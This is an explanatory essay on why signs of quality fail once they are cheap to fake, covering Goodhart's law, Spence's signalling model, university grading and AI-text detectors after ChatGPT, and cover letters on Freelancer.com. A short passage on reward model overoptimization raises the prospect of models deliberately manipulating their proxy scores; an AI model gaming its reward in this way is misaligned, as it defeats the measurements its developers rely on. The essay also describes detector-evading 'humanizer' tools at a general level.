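# When signs of quality become cheap to fake, and how to judge AI output

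## Why a sign of quality can stop working

People often have to judge the quality of things they cannot inspect. An employer cannot watch a stranger do the job before hiring them, and an online shopper cannot test a kettle before buying it. So they rely on a proxy, which is something easier to see that usually comes along with quality, such as a careful application or a high average rating.

A proxy works as long as good things show it more often than bad things do. It can fail suddenly, without looking any different, once somebody finds an easy way to fake it. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that write prose and code on request, have made several familiar proxies easy to fake within a few years. Their developers also rely on proxies, judging models by users' votes, automated tests and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). Economists and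 social scientists had described much of what goes wrong with this approach decades earlier, in work on money supplies, exam grades and job applicants.

Suppose an employer advertises a job and receives many application letters. Some would do for any job, while others respond to the advertisement point by point. The employer cares about how well each applicant would do the work, which no letter shows directly, and uses the tailoring as a proxy for it. Writing a tailored letter is also a signal, an action from which an observer infers a hidden quality. The cost of faking is the time or money a poor worker would need to produce such a letter, perhaps an evening of reading or a fee to a friend who writes well. A poor worker who does this is gaming the proxy, which means raising a score in a way that doesn't raise the quality it stands for. The letter's informativeness is how much seeing it should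 change the employer's estimate of the applicant.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, several central banks relied on statistical relationships between measures of the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and they began to set targets for particular measures. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, later described what followed in an account that a blog reposted as *goodharts law* (2018). Some loosening of the relationships was unsurprising after the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he jokingly offered as a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

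The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) illustrated Goodhart's law with sterling M3, then the preferred British measure of the money supply. Under the law, a statistic that is accurate when people only observe it becomes misleading when they use it for control. The magazine added that the Chancellor had just set M3 a target so ludicrous that nobody would pay it any attention, so the figure would become "as good as gold". People make a number unreliable by acting on it, so a number that everyone ignores can be sound.

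The psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade, and he worried at least as much about the institutions as about the figures. *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes his warning that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of Campbell's examples was a nail factory that makes the largest nails if officials judge it by the weight of its output and the smallest if they judge it by the number of items, which distorts the supply of nails as well as the count. The post's own example is academic publishing, where universities rate researchers by counting papers. To get copied text past plagiarism detectors, some authors ran it through software that swaps in synonyms, and journals printed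 "gullible Bayes" instead of "naive Bayes", the name of a statistical method.

Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, often under Goodhart's name: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and Strathern credited the idea to an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. Her example, which Wikipedia's *Goodhart's law* reproduces, is the 2.1, or upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps to tell students apart. This can happen without any cheating, for instance if all the students work harder.

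### When a signal separates good from bad

These laws describe a tendency, but they don't specify which measures will stop working or how easy faking must become first. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives a more precise answer for signals, using the case of employers who must hire before they can observe how productive someone is. Spence, an economist, used the word "signal" for traits that applicants can change at some cost, especially education, and excluded traits they can't change, such as age. The cost includes time and tedium as well as money. His critical assumption was that the signal costs less for people who are more productive. If the cost and reward are the same for everyone, everyone will make the same choice, and the employer will learn nothing from it.

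Put numbers on the letter. A strong worker knows the field and can write a tailored letter at a cost of $2 in time and trouble. A weak worker has to read up on everything first, at a cost of $8. Being believed strong is worth $5 to either of them. The strong worker gains $3 by writing and the weak worker would lose $3, so only the strong write. An employer who takes every letter-writer for a strong worker turns out to be right and has no reason to change the policy. Spence called such a self-confirming arrangement an equilibrium. The general condition is that the gain from being believed lies between the two costs:

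cost to the good < gain from being believed good < cost to the bad

Spence's example has the same form. Weak workers produce 1 and strong workers produce 2, and the employer pays each group what it believes they produce. An amount *y* of education costs a weak worker *y* and a strong worker *y*/2, and it doesn't make either more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. Weak workers don't get the education if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, and strong workers do if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1. This pay rule therefore separates the two groups perfectly for any *y\** between 1 and 2.

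If the cost of a letter falls to 10 cents for everybody, strong and weak workers both gain $4.90 by writing one. Both therefore write, and the letters come from the same mix of people as the applicant pool. The letters look excellent, so the employer can't tell from reading them that this has happened.

An employer can restore the signal by demanding more of it if the new tool shrinks both costs in proportion, but not if it makes them equal. If the letter had fallen to 2 cents for strong workers and 8 cents for weak ones, everyone would still write one, because both costs are far below $5. But the employer could ask for a hundred times as much work, and strong workers would again pay $2 and weak ones $8. When the cost is 10 cents for both, no demand can separate them. Forty times as much work costs everyone $4, so everyone does it, and sixty times as much costs everyone $6, so no one does.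 Spence made the related point that a difference in cost is necessary for a signal to work but not sufficient, since some available level of the signal must also fall in the right range.

People may also keep using a signal that conveys no information. Spence showed that if employers treat a missing qualification as proof of weakness, both strong and weak applicants can keep buying it, as long as it is cheap enough. He called such qualifications "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Applicants who can produce a tailored letter for 10 cents may likewise go on sending them for years, because anyone who doesn't will look careless.

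The collapse of a signal also has a benefit, because signalling uses up resources. In Spence's example, raising the required level of education improves the sorting "not one bit". If half the workers are strong, everyone in the model would be better off without signalling. Each would earn the average wage of 1.5, which is more than strong workers keep in the separating equilibrium after subtracting the cost of their education. But the model leaves out the value of putting the right people in the right jobs, which Spence acknowledged as a fair objection. When application letters become easier to write, applicants save time, but employers need another way to decide whom to hire.

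Biologists reached much the same condition for animal displays. In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford writes that a signal lasts only if it is harder for fakers to produce than for the honest. Stafford applies this to the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, where the quality of written proposals stopped predicting who got hired after LLMs arrived.

### How far a sign should change an estimate

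In Spence's tidy cases either everyone sends the signal or only the good do. Real signs shift an estimate by degrees, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Write *p* for the share of candidates who are good, *g* for the share of good candidates who show the sign and *b* for the share of bad ones who show it. Then the chance that a candidate who shows the sign is good is

*pg* / (*pg* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

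Suppose 30 out of 100 candidates are good. If 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones send a tailored letter, the employer receives 24 letters from good candidates and 14 from bad ones. That is 24 out of 38, so a letter raises the probability that a candidate is good from 30% to 63%.

Suppose that writing then becomes easy, and 95% of the good candidates and 90% of the bad ones send a tailored letter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 285 good ones and 630 bad ones do so, and the chance that a tailored letter comes from a good candidate is 31%. That is barely higher than the 30% chance that any candidate is good, so the letter now tells the employer almost nothing. Good candidates send tailored letters more often than before, and the average application has improved, but the letter has become a weaker sign because *b* has risen. For an employer who accepts everyone with a tailored letter,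 *b* is the false-positive rate, the share of bad items that a grader passes as good.

How informative a letter is depends on the ratio of *g* to *b*, which has fallen from 4 to about 1.06. At a ratio of 1, a letter carries no information, however polished it is. A missing letter is still some evidence against a candidate, since only 15 of the 85 candidates in 1,000 who do not send one are good, or about 18%. But this applies to fewer than one candidate in eleven, so the letter no longer picks out the best candidates and only screens out a few careless ones.

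### Four ways for a measure to fail

Faking is only one of the ways a measure can stop tracking what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). They call whoever acts on the measure the regulator, and they ask what breaks the statistical relation between the regulator's goal and the measure, or proxy. The basketball example below comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents. The other three examples come from Manheim and Garrabrant, who treat the cobra story as historically doubtful.

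| Variant | What happens | Example | Needs someone who games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest errors | A team drafts basketball players by height alone | No |
| Extremal | Selection moves into a range where the old relation no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low above the speeds its makers designed it for | No |
| Causal | The regulator's own intervention changes the relation | A planner builds many windmills in a windy place, and they alter the wind | No |
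| Adversarial | Someone with other aims acts on the measure | Officials in colonial India pay for dead cobras, and people breed cobras to kill | Yes |

The regressional kind is the mildest, and no one can avoid it entirely. Any imperfect score is quality plus error, so a very high score usually reflects both high quality and an error in the person's favor. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, people who score 20 points above average are, on average, only 10 points above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because a judge who knows how noisy the score is can adjust high scores downward.

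Whether that cure works depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of quality and error mathematically. When the errors are normally distributed, the effect stays weak. When huge errors are rare but much more common than huge differences in quality, the effect becomes strong, and among the top scores a higher score goes with *lower* quality. This could happen in an exam office. If a clerical error adds a thousand points to one script in a thousand, the affected scripts will fill the top of any long list, and a judge who reads only the top will see only those scripts.

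Causal failures are easy to confuse with noise because they start from a real correlation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured how the true quality of a model's answers rises and then falls as training pushes up a proxy score, uses answer length as its example. Informative answers tend to be longer. A system that learns to prefer length and then selects for it will get longer answers that are no better, because length isn't what makes an answer good.

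Only the adversarial kind requires a second party with its own aims, though that party can work through any of the other three. It can flood the regulator with candidates so that flukes rank highest, push the measure into a range where it misleads, or change the number directly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this kind out on the grounds that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their proxies on purpose. It warned that its curves might break down once models could do so.

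### Skill at gaming

Spence's workers differ only in how good they are, and better workers can get the signal more easily. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let people differ in two ways. Each person has a "natural action", which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, and a "gaming ability", which is how easily they can raise their result above that level. High scorers are then a mixture of people with high natural actions and people who are good at gaming. As the stakes rise, scores give more information about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

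A simplified version of the model shows how this happens. Suppose a person's score equals their quality plus the stakes multiplied by their skill at gaming, and that people vary as much in skill as in quality, with the two unrelated. When the stakes are zero, all the variance in scores (a standard measure of spread) reflects quality. When the stakes are 1, half of it does. When the stakes are 2, gaming contributes four times as much variance as quality, so only a fifth reflects quality. Scores also rise with the stakes, but the rise is harmless by itself, because if everyone had the same skill at gaming, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay the same.

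In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik studied how decision-makers should respond to this problem, with examples such as lenders that use credit scores and search engines that rank websites. A naive lender finds in old data that scores track reliability one for one, and sets its terms accordingly. Borrowers respond by inflating their scores. The lender re-estimates and trusts the score less, borrowers adjust again, and the two may settle where the lender gives the score a weight of, say, 0.7, which the data then justify. Frankel and Kartik proved that the lender does better with an even lower weight, perhaps 0.6. Borrowers then have less reason to inflate their scores, so the score becomes more accurate, and this gain outweighs the loss from giving it less weight than the data justify.

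The advice is hard to follow. Once the lender lowers the weight to 0.6, the cleaner data would justify a weight of about 0.75, so the lender is always tempted to raise it again. Borrowers who foresee this will keep polishing their scores. Competition makes the advice harder to follow, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage to banks that don't. The policy suits an organisation that can commit to it and is large enough for people to adapt to its own rules, such as a dominant search engine.

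There is also good evidence that higher stakes do not always muddle a score. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a Brazilian school exam, the ENEM, which the government had long used to compare high schools. Between 2009 and 2017 the country's selective federal universities adopted it for admissions, at different times in different states, so that similar students sat the same exam with very different amounts riding on it. As the muddled-information story would suggest, the gap between private-school and public-school students widened, by roughly 10%, and by most at schools that drilled for the test. Yet scores became *more* informative. Their correlation with whether students stayed in college and graduated rose by roughly 10 to 30%, depending on the outcome. (The results for later earnings were inconclusive, because the students had not been working long enough.)

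Reyes and colleagues found the likely reason by looking at individual questions. Private-school students improved across a broad range of skills, and tended to improve most in those that best predicted success at college, so preparing for the exam was largely preparing for university. Frankel and Kartik had allowed for this, since their result concerns the natural action and an observer may care about something else. Whether higher stakes make a measure less useful therefore depends on what people have to do to score well. If the easiest way is to get better at the skills being measured, raising the stakes can do good, though in Brazil it also favoured students whose families could pay for the preparation.

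### Imitation, luck and tampering

A coarser division than Manheim and Garrabrant's is often more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a score, because it groups failures by what that person could do about them. A high score without quality behind it can come from imitation, luck or tampering.

Imitation means producing the sign itself without the quality. The weak worker's 10-cent letter is a real letter, and the farmed cobra is a real dead cobra, so the judge measures the sign correctly, but it no longer indicates the quality the judge wants. Reading the letters more closely won't help an employer tell weak workers from strong ones. The employer needs a different sign that is still hard to fake, such as an hour of the actual work.

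A sign of quality can mislead through luck, without anyone intending to deceive. If twenty students guess every answer on a true-or-false test of 100 questions, each can expect 50 marks, but the best of them will typically get about 59. A school that admits the top scorer has then admitted a lucky guesser. The expected top score rises with the number of candidates and with the number of attempts each can make before reporting the best. A judge who can test again can easily correct for this by giving the winner new questions, on which a guesser will score 50 on average. Retesting doesn't expose an imitator, who would pass the second test as easily as the first.

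Tampering changes the measurement without changing the work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters the grades. The pupils have neither learned more nor pretended to, and the grades no longer depend on them. They class the case as causal if the teacher relies on the grades, and as adversarial if the teacher answers to someone else who does. New exam questions don't help if the same teacher records the marks. The judge has to keep the people or programs being assessed from having any access to the scoring.

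## University coursework and grades

An employer who hires a graduate relies on marks that university staff gave earlier, often for essays and problem sets that nobody watched the student write. There are two accounts of why those marks are informative, and both can be true of the same degree. The first is that a degree certifies that the graduate has learned something, such as how to write a report or debug a program that was beyond them three years before. The second is that a degree sorts people. Finishing a hard course takes ability and persistence, so the people who finish are a select group even if they forget the whole syllabus. Spence's model is purely about sorting, since education in it makes nobody more productive.

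Using an LLM to write coursework undermines the grade, but the remedy depends on what the grade is for. If grades only sort students by ability, a test on any subject will do, as long as weak students find it hard and students have to sit it themselves. If grades certify learning, the test has to cover the skills employers want. But better testing won't help students who never learn because they skip the practice.

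Some students seem to be using AI to skip the work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares word problems on an online maths platform, which are easy to give to an LLM, with graph problems, which are harder. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems when they were unsupervised, but did not change under supervision. If students had simply become quicker at maths, they would have been quicker under supervision too. The news site The Decoder describes a study of more than 26,000 secondary pupils in central China, whose homework scores rose by 18% in the six months after they started using AI, while their exam scores fell by 20%.

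Unsupervised coursework is the weakest part of university grading because the marker sees only the finished product. Cheating on it used to require a willing friend or a fee to an essay mill, a business that writes essays to order, and enough students did their own work to make the marks a rough but usable guide to ability. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites two earlier pieces of research in which the same people took tests with and without supervision. The correlations between the two sets of scores were 0.58 and 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

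### AI-written answers at the University of Reading

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2023, in which researchers entered AI-written answers in real exams at the University of Reading in England. They used 33 fake student accounts in five modules of the psychology degree. Students sat these exams online at home and wrote either short answers or a 1,500-word essay. The researchers gave each question to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a standard prompt. They submitted the resulting 63 scripts almost unedited, and real students submitted 1,134. The markers did not know about the experiment, but nearly all of them knew that students might use ChatGPT, and they had guidance on spotting suspicious work.

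Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 AI scripts, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of those four cases. The undetected scripts scored about half a degree class higher than the students' scripts on average, or roughly five marks out of 100. Only 16% of students beat the median AI script on their module. The AI scripts did worse than most students in the one final-year module, but that module had only three AI scripts.

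Some of the real students may also have used ChatGPT, and the researchers could not tell how many, so the study did not cleanly compare AI with unaided people. The marking software also had no AI detector. Even so, the AI scripts, which took no knowledge of psychology to produce, got high marks more often than the students' scripts. A good mark was no evidence of learning if the student might have used GPT-4, and models have improved greatly since.

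### Grades since ChatGPT

If students are using LLMs this way, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on take-home work. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested this using about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas. He measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of required tasks that involved writing or coding, based on syllabuses from just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of such tasks than in courses with none. Few courses are that exposed, and for the average course, where writing and coding are 24% of the tasks, the estimate implies an extra rise of about 3 points.

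Chirikov found that exposure to AI made almost no difference to grades in courses where homework counted for 30% of the grade or less. The effect of full exposure was 16 points larger in courses where homework counted for more. If LLMs had made students better writers and programmers, grades should have risen in the exam-heavy courses too.

*Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) found a smaller effect at an Israeli university. It compared courses where take-home work or presentations made up at least 40% of the grade with courses where they made up at most 10%. After ChatGPT's release, average grades in the take-home courses rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 more than in the other courses. The chance of failing fell by about 30%.

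At a large university in the American Midwest, however, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found no robust effect on grades. For a course graded entirely on unsupervised work, they estimated a rise of 0.01 grade points on a four-point scale if the pandemic's effects on grading had faded by 2023, and 0.07 if those effects had persisted. They could rule out a rise of more than 0.11, less than half the step from B− to B. They also criticised the Israeli result, which loses statistical significance in the strictest comparisons.

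The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put all the estimates on a common scale, most of the differences were within the margin of error. The remaining dispute is over whether effects of this size matter, and average grades can't settle that. The average can rise without changing how students rank, if everyone's grade rises equally, and it can stay the same under a grading curve even when the wrong students get the As. Hausman and colleagues in fact found no clear rise in courses with standardised grading.

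Final grades still seem to pick out the stronger students. Before the pandemic, students who scored 100 points higher on the SAT, an American admissions test, earned grades about 0.21 points higher in the same course. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that this link has not weakened detectably more in courses with more unsupervised work. But most final grades combine homework with exams, and homework looks worse by itself. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared homework with supervised exams in small classes at one university in China. Homework still partly predicted exam results in business calculus, but the link collapsed in more advanced courses. Handwritten homework held up no better than online homework.

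The most extreme case is an economics course at Brown University in spring 2026, which Topaz and Bahl analysed. Scores on the take-home midterm were so high that the professor made the final supervised. Of the 86 students, 27 dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 had averaged 95.7 out of 100 on the midterm and averaged 48.8 on the final. A harder final could explain the lower average, but the strongest students should still have scored near the top. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.06, so midterm scores barely predicted final scores. Topaz and Bahl concluded that something had removed the usual correlation between the two exams. The cause could have been AI-written midterms or a final that tested largely different material. The scores alone aren't enough to determine which it was, or which students cheated, if any did.

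*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) reports that when a compulsory business course in Norway replaced its take-home exam with a supervised, closed-book one in 2025, the failure rate rose to 18.4%, from between 3% and 6% in the previous four years. The share of top grades hardly changed. The failure rate was just as low in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so much of the increase may come from losing the textbook and working under time pressure rather than from losing access to LLMs.

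Employers may already be responding. According to a press release carried by WBOC, an American broadcaster, the share of employers on the job site Handshake asking for a grade average of at least 3.5 rose from about 9% in 2020 to nearly 25% in 2026. If the figures are right, more employers are asking for high grades, but this will help them only where such grades are still harder for weak students to get.

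### AI-text detectors

A reliable detector would let universities keep coursework as it is. Detectors give a text a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which it counts as AI-written. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more AI-written texts missed. The score is also easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" might mean the chance that an AI wrote the essay, the chance that the student used AI at some stage, or the fraction of the text that looks like AI.

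Early AI detectors often mistook the work of non-native English speakers for AI output. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays AI-generated. The figure fell to 11.6% after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, so the detectors flagged fewer essays when an AI had actually helped. Some detectors still have this problem. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares several on academic texts that non-native speakers wrote before ChatGPT was released, and finds false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. The detectors that judge a text by how predictable its words are had the highest rates.

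The best commercial detectors now do very well on unedited text. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested three of them on 495 passages that people wrote before ChatGPT and on AI text from simple prompts. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai wrongly flagged 3.8% of them, and no detector missed more than 0.7% of the AI text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also reports good results for commercial detectors on longer texts, but lower accuracy on passages under 50 words.

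Small error rates add up over a degree. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) notes that false-positive rates are higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several. A detector that raises no false alarms in 495 passages could still have a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. At that rate, about 6% of honest students would be falsely flagged at least once in ten essays if errors were random. But errors that depend on writing style aren't random, so a detector may flag the same honest student repeatedly, and the second flag will look like confirmation of the first.

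Detectors become less accurate when someone edits the text, because they use only its wording. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of published papers and on AI rewrites of them. Neither detector flagged any original from 2013–15. When an LLM had only polished the original abstract, they flagged 38% to 80% of the results, depending on the detector and the period. After the AI versions were run through a "humanizer", a program that rewords text to evade detectors, more than 96% went undetected. High detector scores had been associated with long words and academic vocabulary, and the humanizer's output contained less of both. A student who used an LLM only to polish the English in their own work could therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who had AI supply the ideas and then used a humanizer.

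The texts were abstracts rather than student essays, and the polishing prompt called for more than grammar corrections. Detectors have done better in other tests. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 documents, and one detector did well even on disguised text. But anyone who builds a tool to disguise AI text can test it against the same detectors.

Evasion also makes the remaining flags less trustworthy. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 180 AI essays and 8 honest ones, so 96% of its flags are right. If the cheats all use a humanizer and the detector catches only 4% of their essays, it still wrongly flags 8 honest essays but catches only 8 AI ones, so half of its flags are wrong.

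A record of how the student worked is better evidence than the finished text. In a C programming course at Purdue University, a server saves successive versions of each student's homework. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches these versions for techniques the course hasn't taught and for large blocks of code that appear faster than anyone could type. Three members of staff each spent about eight hours reviewing the highest-scoring cases. They found sufficient evidence against 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first midterm (45.7%). Those students averaged 61.9% on supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the others, which suggests that the reviewers mostly identified the right students. The gap doesn't show that LLMs made them worse programmers, since weaker students may be more likely to use them. A student who knows about the record can also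 avoid the speed check by typing in an LLM's answer slowly.

### Supervised and oral exams

The alternative is to watch students work. Princeton University scheduled 168 take-home finals in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, according to Topaz and Bahl. Its faculty then voted to have instructors supervise all in-person exams from July 2026, after more than a century of relying on an honour code (Hoodline, 2026). Such changes are far from universal. At the Midwestern university that Zumel Dumlao and colleagues studied, the typical student's courses still based at least half of the grade on unsupervised work in the years after ChatGPT's release.

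Supervision makes good grades hard to fake again. As with the Brazilian entrance exam, the easiest way to do well may then be to learn the material. But a supervised exam can't test everything a degree is supposed to teach. Chirikov gives as examples a well-researched essay, a software project and an empirical analysis, all of which take sustained work. A university that drops these because students can fake them will have more trustworthy grades for a narrower set of skills. Timed exams also reward people who stay calm under pressure. Scarfe and colleagues mention that home exams cost less and were easier to access for students with mental health conditions or responsibilities outside university.

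Oral exams can cover some of what written exams miss. A student can do a long project at home and then explain to an examiner why they chose one method over another. Students who have never read their project will struggle. A student may still pass by studying an AI-written project closely enough to defend it, but will have learned a good deal by doing so. The main drawback is the staff time required. Twenty minutes with each of Purdue's 584 students would take one examiner about 195 hours, compared with 24 staff hours for the homework review. Oral exams also can't be marked anonymously, and they may favour confident speakers.

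### Grading work done with AI

Some object that all this protects the wrong skill, because graduates will use AI at work and a university that bans it is testing them under conditions they will never meet again. Hausman and colleagues found some support for the idea that using AI well is a skill students can learn. Students who had taken AI-compatible courses in their first year after ChatGPT's release scored about 0.9 points higher in second-year courses of the same kind. They scored about half a point lower in courses where AI was little help, but that difference was within the margin of error.

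The objection is a good reason to grade work done with AI, but not to accept any good essay as evidence of skill in using it. An employer can buy the same LLM, so an applicant's value depends on how much they add to it. At the University of Reading, pasting in the question was enough to outscore most students, so a mark on that task would mainly measure the model, even if the university allowed its use.

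A grade for AI-assisted work would need a baseline. Before setting an assignment, the instructor could run it through the model with a simple prompt and mark the result. If the model alone gets 70, a student's 72 is weak evidence of the student's own ability. The assignment would have to leave room for students to score above the baseline, for instance by including data with errors that the model tends to miss. Every student would need access to the same model, or the grade would partly measure who could pay for a better one.

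The transcript would also need a separate mark for supervised work without AI, because an employer may want to know whether a graduate can tell when the model is wrong. The AI-assisted mark should include the model's name and the date, because a newer model may need only a single prompt to produce work that used to take skill.

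## Job applications on Freelancer.com

Employers who want more information than grades provide usually ask for a written application. Much of the best evidence on how LLMs have affected such applications comes from Freelancer.com, one of the largest online marketplaces for short remote jobs such as building a website. The platform stores nearly everything an employer sees about an applicant, along with the applicant's clicks, so economists can estimate how much a tailored application was worth before and after LLMs.

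An employer posts a short description of the job and a budget. Each interested worker sends a bid, which is the price they would charge, and a proposal, which is a short cover letter. The platform ranks the applicants by a reputation score based on past work and reviews. The employer reads some of the proposals, often starts private chats with a few applicants, and hires one applicant or nobody. Researchers call these chats callbacks because they serve as interviews. According to Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Dartmouth's business school, employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

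On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer without announcing it beforehand. Workers on the Plus plan (about $9 a month) or a higher plan could click a button to generate a proposal from the job post and their own profile, then edit it or send it as it was. Employers could not see who had the tool or who had used it. Workers could already use ChatGPT to fake a tailored proposal, but they had to paste each job post into it.

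### The value of a tailored proposal

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) analysed 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. They used an LLM to score the proposals on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered things a worker could reuse in every application, such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker. In a small check, the LLM's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

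Galdin and Silbert also estimated effort from the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT's release, this time averaged about a minute and a half for a proposal of around 90 words.

Even that small effort made proposals informative. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored (a typical difference between proposals) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26, a large effect for jobs in this price range. The effect came from the job-specific questions, while scores on the reusable qualities made no detectable difference.

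Tailoring probably predicted five-star completion because it reflected the care a worker had taken. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal scored higher for tailoring. Workers who spent longer were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for this time, the link between tailoring and five-star completion shrank by about 41%.

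Employers valued tailoring much less after LLMs spread. In applications from late March 2024 onwards, they valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring at about $15. Proposals from the platform's tool averaged 11.9 on the 18-point scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the tool's proposals, those that took more time scored lower.

Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the tailoring scale went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker would complete the job with a five-star rating. Afterwards, the estimate was almost exactly zero. The later sample is smaller, with 1,659 hires rather than 8,185, but large enough to rule out a link even a third as strong as before. These comparisons cover only workers who were hired, so they can miss part of what a proposal would have revealed about the other applicants.

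Proposals' scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer showed who would do the job well. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted five-star completion almost as strongly as before, but employers can't see it. They were still paying $15 for tailoring, perhaps because many had not yet noticed that it no longer predicted success.

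### A simulated market without proposals

These results don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse workers. LLMs may also have changed how well freelancers code and which jobs employers post. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removed the proposals from the model.

The model adds prices to Spence's account of signalling. Each worker knows two things that the employer doesn't: their ability *a*, and *c*, the lowest pay at which they would take the job. They choose a bid *b* and an amount of effort *e* to put into the proposal. Their expected gain is

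*P*(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *C*(*e*, *a*)

where *P* is the chance of getting the job and *C* is the cost of the effort, which they bear even if they lose. As in Spence's model, effort costs abler workers less. Effort and luck together determine how tailored the proposal turns out. The employer sees the proposal, the bid and facts such as reputation and country, estimates each worker's ability from them, and hires whoever seems the best value, or nobody.

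Galdin and Silbert then worked backwards from what workers did. The data show how the chance of getting a job varies with the bid and with effort. Suppose a worker who bids $140 has a 4% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.05 percentage points. Bidding one dollar more would gain the worker 4 cents on average and lose them 0.05% of the profit from the job. If $140 is the worker's best bid, the gain and loss must be equal, so the profit is $80 and *c* is $60.

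The same reasoning can be used to estimate a worker's ability. If another minute on the proposal would raise the chance of being hired by 0.1 percentage points, that minute is worth 8 cents to this worker. Since the worker stops there, avoiding another minute of effort must also be worth about 8 cents to them. A worker who continues for longer for the same reward must find the effort easier, which the model treats as higher ability.

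The model therefore estimates "ability" from how people apply, rather than from a coding test or the finished work. It assumes, without testing, that tailoring an application takes abler workers less effort, although the five-star ratings are separate evidence for this. The model estimates that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability is one standard deviation higher. Reputation, country and how soon a worker found the job post explain only about 3% of the variation in ability.

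In the simulation, workers compete on their bids alone, and employers judge ability from the other information they can see. Everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT. Employers then hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed such a change on Freelancer.com itself.

The damage is worse than if employers had only lost the ability to tell workers apart, because without proposals price matters more, and abler workers tend to need somewhat higher pay. The able workers with the highest costs lose most, and their chance of getting a job falls by 24%. Employers as a group are roughly as well off as before, because they hire weaker workers but the average winning bid falls by 5%. Workers as a group lose about 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spend time on proposals.

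The simulation removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring more than half its old weight. It also keeps the weight employers give to reputation unchanged. For both reasons, the real shift towards weaker workers may well have been smaller than the simulated one.

### The first months of the AI Bid Writer

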